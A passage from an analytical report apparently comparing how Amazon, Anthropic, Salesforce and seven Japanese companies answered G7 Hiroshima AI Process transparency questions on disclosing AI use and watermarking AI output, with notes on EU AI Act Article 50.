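| Nova Micro, Lite, Pro and Premier | Text | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Amazon says that Reel and Canvas mark everything they generate and that Sonic marks all its speech. This is a clearer statement of coverage than most of what Google, OpenAI and Microsoft offered. But Amazon gives no error rates, and no test results to support its description of the Sonic watermark as robust. In another answer, it says that users can verify whether content came from Nova models, but doesn't specify which users or which types of content.

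The entry for Nova Reel was out of date when Amazon filed. According to AWS News Feed's *Announcing Content Credentials for Amazon Nova Reel 1.1* (2025), a summary of a company announcement, videos made with version 1.1 have had Content Credentials since 17 June 2025. The metadata names the model and the service. Amazon therefore left out a measure it had introduced four months earlier, which would have strengthened its answer.

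A passage about video processing also seems to be old. Amazon says it is working to add Content Credentials to AWS Elemental MediaConvert, a service that converts video files for broadcast and streaming. C2PA used almost the same words when it announced Amazon's membership thirteen months before the filing. AWS's undated documentation page *Content authenticity with C2PA manifests* describes the function as available for MP4 files. Amazon probably assembled at least part of the answer from earlier announcements without checking what had changed since.

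Amazon's filing also omits useful details from earlier announcements. AWS's *Announcing Content Credentials for Amazon Titan Image Generator* (2024) states that the metadata is on by default and records the model, the platform and the type of task. Action 7 of the G7 code calls for this kind of identification.

Amazon's answer to question 6b cites only its work with bodies such as C2PA. A post on the AWS media blog describes a more concrete example, SENTINEL, which applies Microsoft's recovery idea to synthetic speech. The system adds a watermark as the speech is generated. If another program later strips the signed credential from the file, the watermark can be used to retrieve the credential from a database.

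### The second round

Microsoft submitted a second report for the third quarter of 2026, which the OECD published on 2 October. IT Brief Australia, a technology news site, reports that Microsoft also contributed to the informal OECD-led task force that developed version 2.0 of the form.

Amazon had not filed again by 30 November 2026, so the OECD's list still has only the company's 2025 report, which does not mention the credentials on Nova Reel.

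## Anthropic, Salesforce and the other filers

Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon each reported at least one working mark on AI output, but Anthropic, Salesforce and seven large Japanese companies reported none. Most of these nine companies described notices, contracts or research instead, and one answered question 5b with only "No".

### Anthropic's answers of April 2025

Anthropic filed on 15 April 2025, the same day as OpenAI and Microsoft. In answer to question 5a, Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) lists several ways of telling people that its chatbot, Claude, is an AI system. Users see a reminder when they sign up that they will be interacting with an AI assistant, and reminders during conversations that Claude can make mistakes. The consumer terms of service also contain disclaimers. Developers who build products on Claude get documentation about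 the nature of the AI and how best to implement it.

For a company's own chatbot, Anthropic's answer is better than Google's or OpenAI's because it specifies when the user sees each notice. But people who never open an account don't see these notices. If a bank runs its help desk on Claude, for example, the bank has to tell its customers that they are talking to an AI. Anthropic's usage policy required businesses to do this, but its answer to 5a mentions only the documentation, while OpenAI cited its equivalent rule.

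Anthropic answers 5b in one sentence, which refers readers to a section of its Transparency Hub, the part of its website that describes its safety practices. Its answer to 6b, on research, refers to the same section.

### How the linked answer changed

Anthropic updated the hub on 28 August 2025, four months after filing. The relevant section was then two sentences long. Anthropic wrote that Claude produced text and text-to-speech voice output. It added that watermarks are mostly for images, "which we do not currently provide", and that it was keeping up with developments in the field.

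By 23 July 2026, Anthropic had dropped the remark about images. The second sentence now said that the company had explored watermarking and was "preparing for compliance with applicable laws by the relevant legal deadlines", without naming the laws.

The earlier text gives a reason for not using watermarks, while the later one suggests that Anthropic expects to need them. Both have served as the answer to 5b in a filing that the OECD dates to April 2025. Someone who followed the reference in August 2026 would have found a text written fifteen months after the filing, and nothing in the filing showed that the text had changed. The filing also refers readers to sections called "Security During External Testing" and "Information Sharing on Risks and Threats", but Anthropic had renamed the first by August 2025 and the second by July 2026.

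One advantage of links is that a company can keep the linked page current. Amazon wrote its answer out in full, and part of it was out of date on the day it filed. A link to a dated copy would preserve what the company said at the time. Anthropic has a PDF of the August 2025 version, so outsiders can see what changed.

The remark about images was a weak reason even in 2025, because Google was already watermarking text from Gemini and OpenAI had reported an inaudible watermark on synthetic speech. Both versions of the hub list Claude's voice output without indicating whether Anthropic marks it.

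The OECD published a second report from Anthropic on 2 October 2026. It covers the second quarter, which ended about three weeks before the hub's July revision. On the new form, a link alone is no longer a complete answer on provenance.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act removes the distinction that Anthropic drew in 2025 between images and other output. Article 50 requires providers of systems that generate synthetic text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable format, so that others can detect that it is AI-generated. This requirement covers both Claude's text and its speech.

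The marks must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. Systems that only assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter what the user supplied are exempt. For example, a program that corrects the spelling in a letter doesn't have to mark the letter.

The marking duty began to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that year gave providers until 2 December for systems on the market before August. OpenAI announced its text watermark for ChatGPT users in the EU between these two dates.

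Article 50 has separate rules on notices and visible labels. Providers must design AI systems so that people who interact with them directly know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Organisations that use AI to make deepfakes must disclose that the content is artificial. The same applies to AI-written text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

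These rules also bind companies outside the EU that sell AI systems there. Breaches can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

A voluntary code of practice sets out how companies can meet the marking and labelling duties. Its first draft, from December 2025, called for providers to combine several techniques, including metadata and invisible watermarks, because no single technique was good enough. Text is harder to mark than images, since copying a paragraph out of a chat window removes any metadata. Google announced in 2026 that it was signing the code. Companies that don't sign must still comply with Article 50 and find their own way to show that they do.

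### Salesforce and its customers

Salesforce sells software that businesses use to manage sales, marketing and customer service. Its product Agentforce lets businesses set up AI agents that answer customers or carry out tasks. The people who receive the agents' output are therefore often customers of those businesses, and Salesforce may have no direct contact with them.

Salesforce's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers question 5a with principles, product features and rules. It begins with consent for training data, which has little to do with telling users about AI. It then says that notices built into Salesforce's agents make clear whether a message or action is AI-generated. It gives the example of a disclaimer in an AI-written email that "might explain" that the content was generated automatically, but does not make clear whether Salesforce's products add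 one. The company's AI Acceptable Use Policy, the firmest part of the answer, requires customers to tell people when they are interacting with an AI feature.

In answer to 5b, Salesforce says all its AI features must carry a disclaimer or notice about generative AI and its risks. Its use policy also forbids customers from misleading people into thinking that a human created AI-generated content. Salesforce reports no watermark or signed metadata, although its answer to 5a mentions watermarks as an example of good transparency.

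Salesforce's report does describe Audit Trail, a log in which a customer's administrators can see which content AI generated. If a shop uses Agentforce to answer a complaint by email, its administrator can look up the reply in the log and confirm that AI wrote it. Within the shop, this is better evidence than a text watermark, which a detector can miss. But the person who complained can't see the log, and nothing in the email links back to it. Audit Trail therefore "enables users to identify" AI content, in the words of question 5b, only if the user is the shop rather than the person who complained.

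Putting the duty on customers is reasonable, because the shop controls what appears on its website and in its emails. But the rule works only if someone notices breaches. Elsewhere in the filing, Salesforce says it reviews reported incidents against its Acceptable Use Policy and logs the reviews. It doesn't say whether it looks for undisclosed agents itself, or how many breaches it has found.

For 6b, Salesforce reports research into what its customers expect from watermarking and attribution. It also cites its membership of the Data Provenance Initiative, a research group that mainly studies where AI training data come from, which is a different problem from identifying AI-generated content.

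### Seven Japanese companies

Of the seven Japanese companies, NTT (2025), KDDI and SoftBank are telecommunications groups. NEC, Fujitsu and Hitachi are electronics and IT groups, and Rakuten runs an online marketplace and other internet services. The table summarises their first-round answers and those of Anthropic and Salesforce.

| Filer | How people learn that they are dealing with AI | Answer on marking output |
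|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Notices at sign-up, in the terms and in conversations | Link to its Transparency Hub |
| Salesforce | Notices in products; customers must disclose AI use | Disclaimers and a log for administrators |
| NTT | Guidelines and explanatory sessions | Left to service agreements |
| NEC | Licence agreements | Customers told in advance |
| Fujitsu | Explanations during the contract process | Not in use; research under way |
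| Hitachi | Contracts and specification documents | Explained in contracts; research under way |
| KDDI | A principle that includes disclosing AI use | Not deployed; research under way |
| SoftBank | A principle of telling users that AI is in use | Research under way |
| Rakuten | "N/A" | "No" |

The companies in this section, together with Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon, make up 13 of the 25 first-round filers. Four of the 13 mark at least some output. Four rely on notices or agreements (Anthropic, Salesforce, NTT and NEC). Another four describe research but no mark in use (Fujitsu, Hitachi, KDDI and SoftBank), and NEC also reports research on detecting AI output. Rakuten reports no marks and is the only one of the 13 that answers "N/A" on notices.

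The count leaves out the other 12 filers: ABEJA, AI21 Labs, Data Privacy and AI, Fayston Preparatory School, Infosys, KYP.ai, MGOIT, Milestone, Preferred Networks, TELUS, TELUS Digital and West Lake. It therefore can't give a percentage for the whole first round.

#### NTT and the user experience

NTT gives the clearest reason for not labelling its output. Its language-model services produced only text, and it says a message identifying text as AI-generated "may affect the user experience". It therefore leaves such messages to its service agreements. If it adds image generation, it will look at the available technical tools.

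This is a reason against visible labels but not against invisible watermarks, which add no message. In Google's live test of SynthID, users rated watermarked and ordinary answers about equally. NTT might have had other reasons for not using a watermark, such as cost or poor detection in short texts, but it doesn't mention any.

NTT's answer to 5b opens with a paragraph about agreements with its data suppliers, which doesn't address the question. Its answer to 6b largely repeats the passage about user experience and describes no research on provenance.

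#### Business customers and contracts

Fujitsu, Hitachi and NEC say that they mainly serve businesses or public bodies, and that they tell these customers about the AI in contracts or other documents. But if an insurer uses the system to write to a policyholder, the policyholder doesn't see the insurer's contract with the vendor. Companies that sell to businesses can also mark AI content, as Microsoft and Amazon do by watermarking images that business customers generate through their cloud services.

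NEC's answers are the hardest to interpret. For 5a, it says only that it prepares an end-user licence agreement for each AI model and system, without saying whether the agreement tells people that they are using AI. For 5b, which asks about provenance standards, it names OWASP, a software security organisation. The same wording appears in its answer to an earlier question about risk management, so NEC may have copied it from there. Elsewhere, NEC says it updated its policies on image generation services because of copyright risks. It doesn't say whether it offers such services to customers or only uses them, and it doesn't describe any mark for images.

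#### Research without deployment

Fujitsu answers 5b: "Currently, Fujitsu is not using these." It then describes a Japanese government project to build a platform against disinformation. Fujitsu argues that detecting deepfakes one at a time is only a partial solution, and that a reliable judgement also requires gathering and comparing related evidence. The platform could help people assess suspicious material from any source, including unmarked material, but it wouldn't mark Fujitsu's own output.

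KDDI says it hasn't deployed any of its research on provenance. Its research subsidiary is studying watermarks that identify an image's source and ways to detect machine-translated text. For the work on translated text, KDDI cites a 2021 paper on "round-trip" translation, which translates a passage into another language and back, then compares the result with the original. Text from a translation program tends to change less than text written by a person, so the comparison could reveal a machine translation. The paper predates ChatGPT and was not about chatbot answers.

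Hitachi is researching multi-layered watermarks for AI-generated text. It says it has no large language model of its own, which could make such a watermark difficult to use. Methods like SynthID act as the model generates each word, so to use one, Hitachi would have to run the model itself or get the supplier's cooperation.

SoftBank's answer to 5b could easily mislead readers because it says that the company researches detection, labelling and watermarking with reference to international standards, but not whether any product uses them. SoftBank says only under 6b that it is "still in the research and development stage". It also mentions research on fingerprinting its models, which would help SoftBank prove that it owns a model but would not help a reader identify text the model generated.

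#### Rakuten's one-word answers

Rakuten answers "N/A" to 5a, "No" to 5b and "N/A" to 6b. The "No" is more useful than several longer answers because readers can't mistake it for a description of a working mark.

The "N/A" to 5a is harder to understand. The question covers AI systems the filer developed, and Rakuten says elsewhere that it developed two sets of language models, Rakuten AI 7B and Rakuten AI 2.0, and released them for anyone to use. Rakuten might consider notices the responsibility of whoever builds a product on these models. That would be fair, since other people run the models on their own computers and can remove any notice or watermark the software adds. But the same filing mentions Rakuten AI for Business, and Rakuten doesn't explain why the question wouldn't apply to that.

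All the companies in the table except SoftBank have since filed under version 2.0.

### Large firms and small ones

The OECD reached a similar conclusion in its September 2025 analysis. According to a summary carried by EACCNY, the New York chapter of the European American Chamber of Commerce, watermarks, cryptographic signatures and Content Credentials "remain limited beyond some large firms".

What the companies make explains the difference better than their size does. All nine companies without a reported mark are in the largest size category in Bogen and colleagues' table of filers, as are Google and Microsoft. The four that mark output all offer image generators, and watermarks and Content Credentials are most developed for images. Anthropic and NTT both said that they didn't generate images.

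The OECD's finding also covers the three smallest filers, which are not included in the count of 13: MGOIT in Romania, Data Privacy and AI in Germany, and West Lake in the United States. All three had filed by early April 2025, in time for the analysis.

A small company may not need to build its own marks. If it generates pictures through OpenAI's API, most of them now come with Content Credentials and a SynthID watermark, and the company only has to keep the metadata when it resizes or compresses the files. Marks from a few large suppliers can therefore appear on the products of many small firms, including firms that would truthfully report having no provenance technology of their own.
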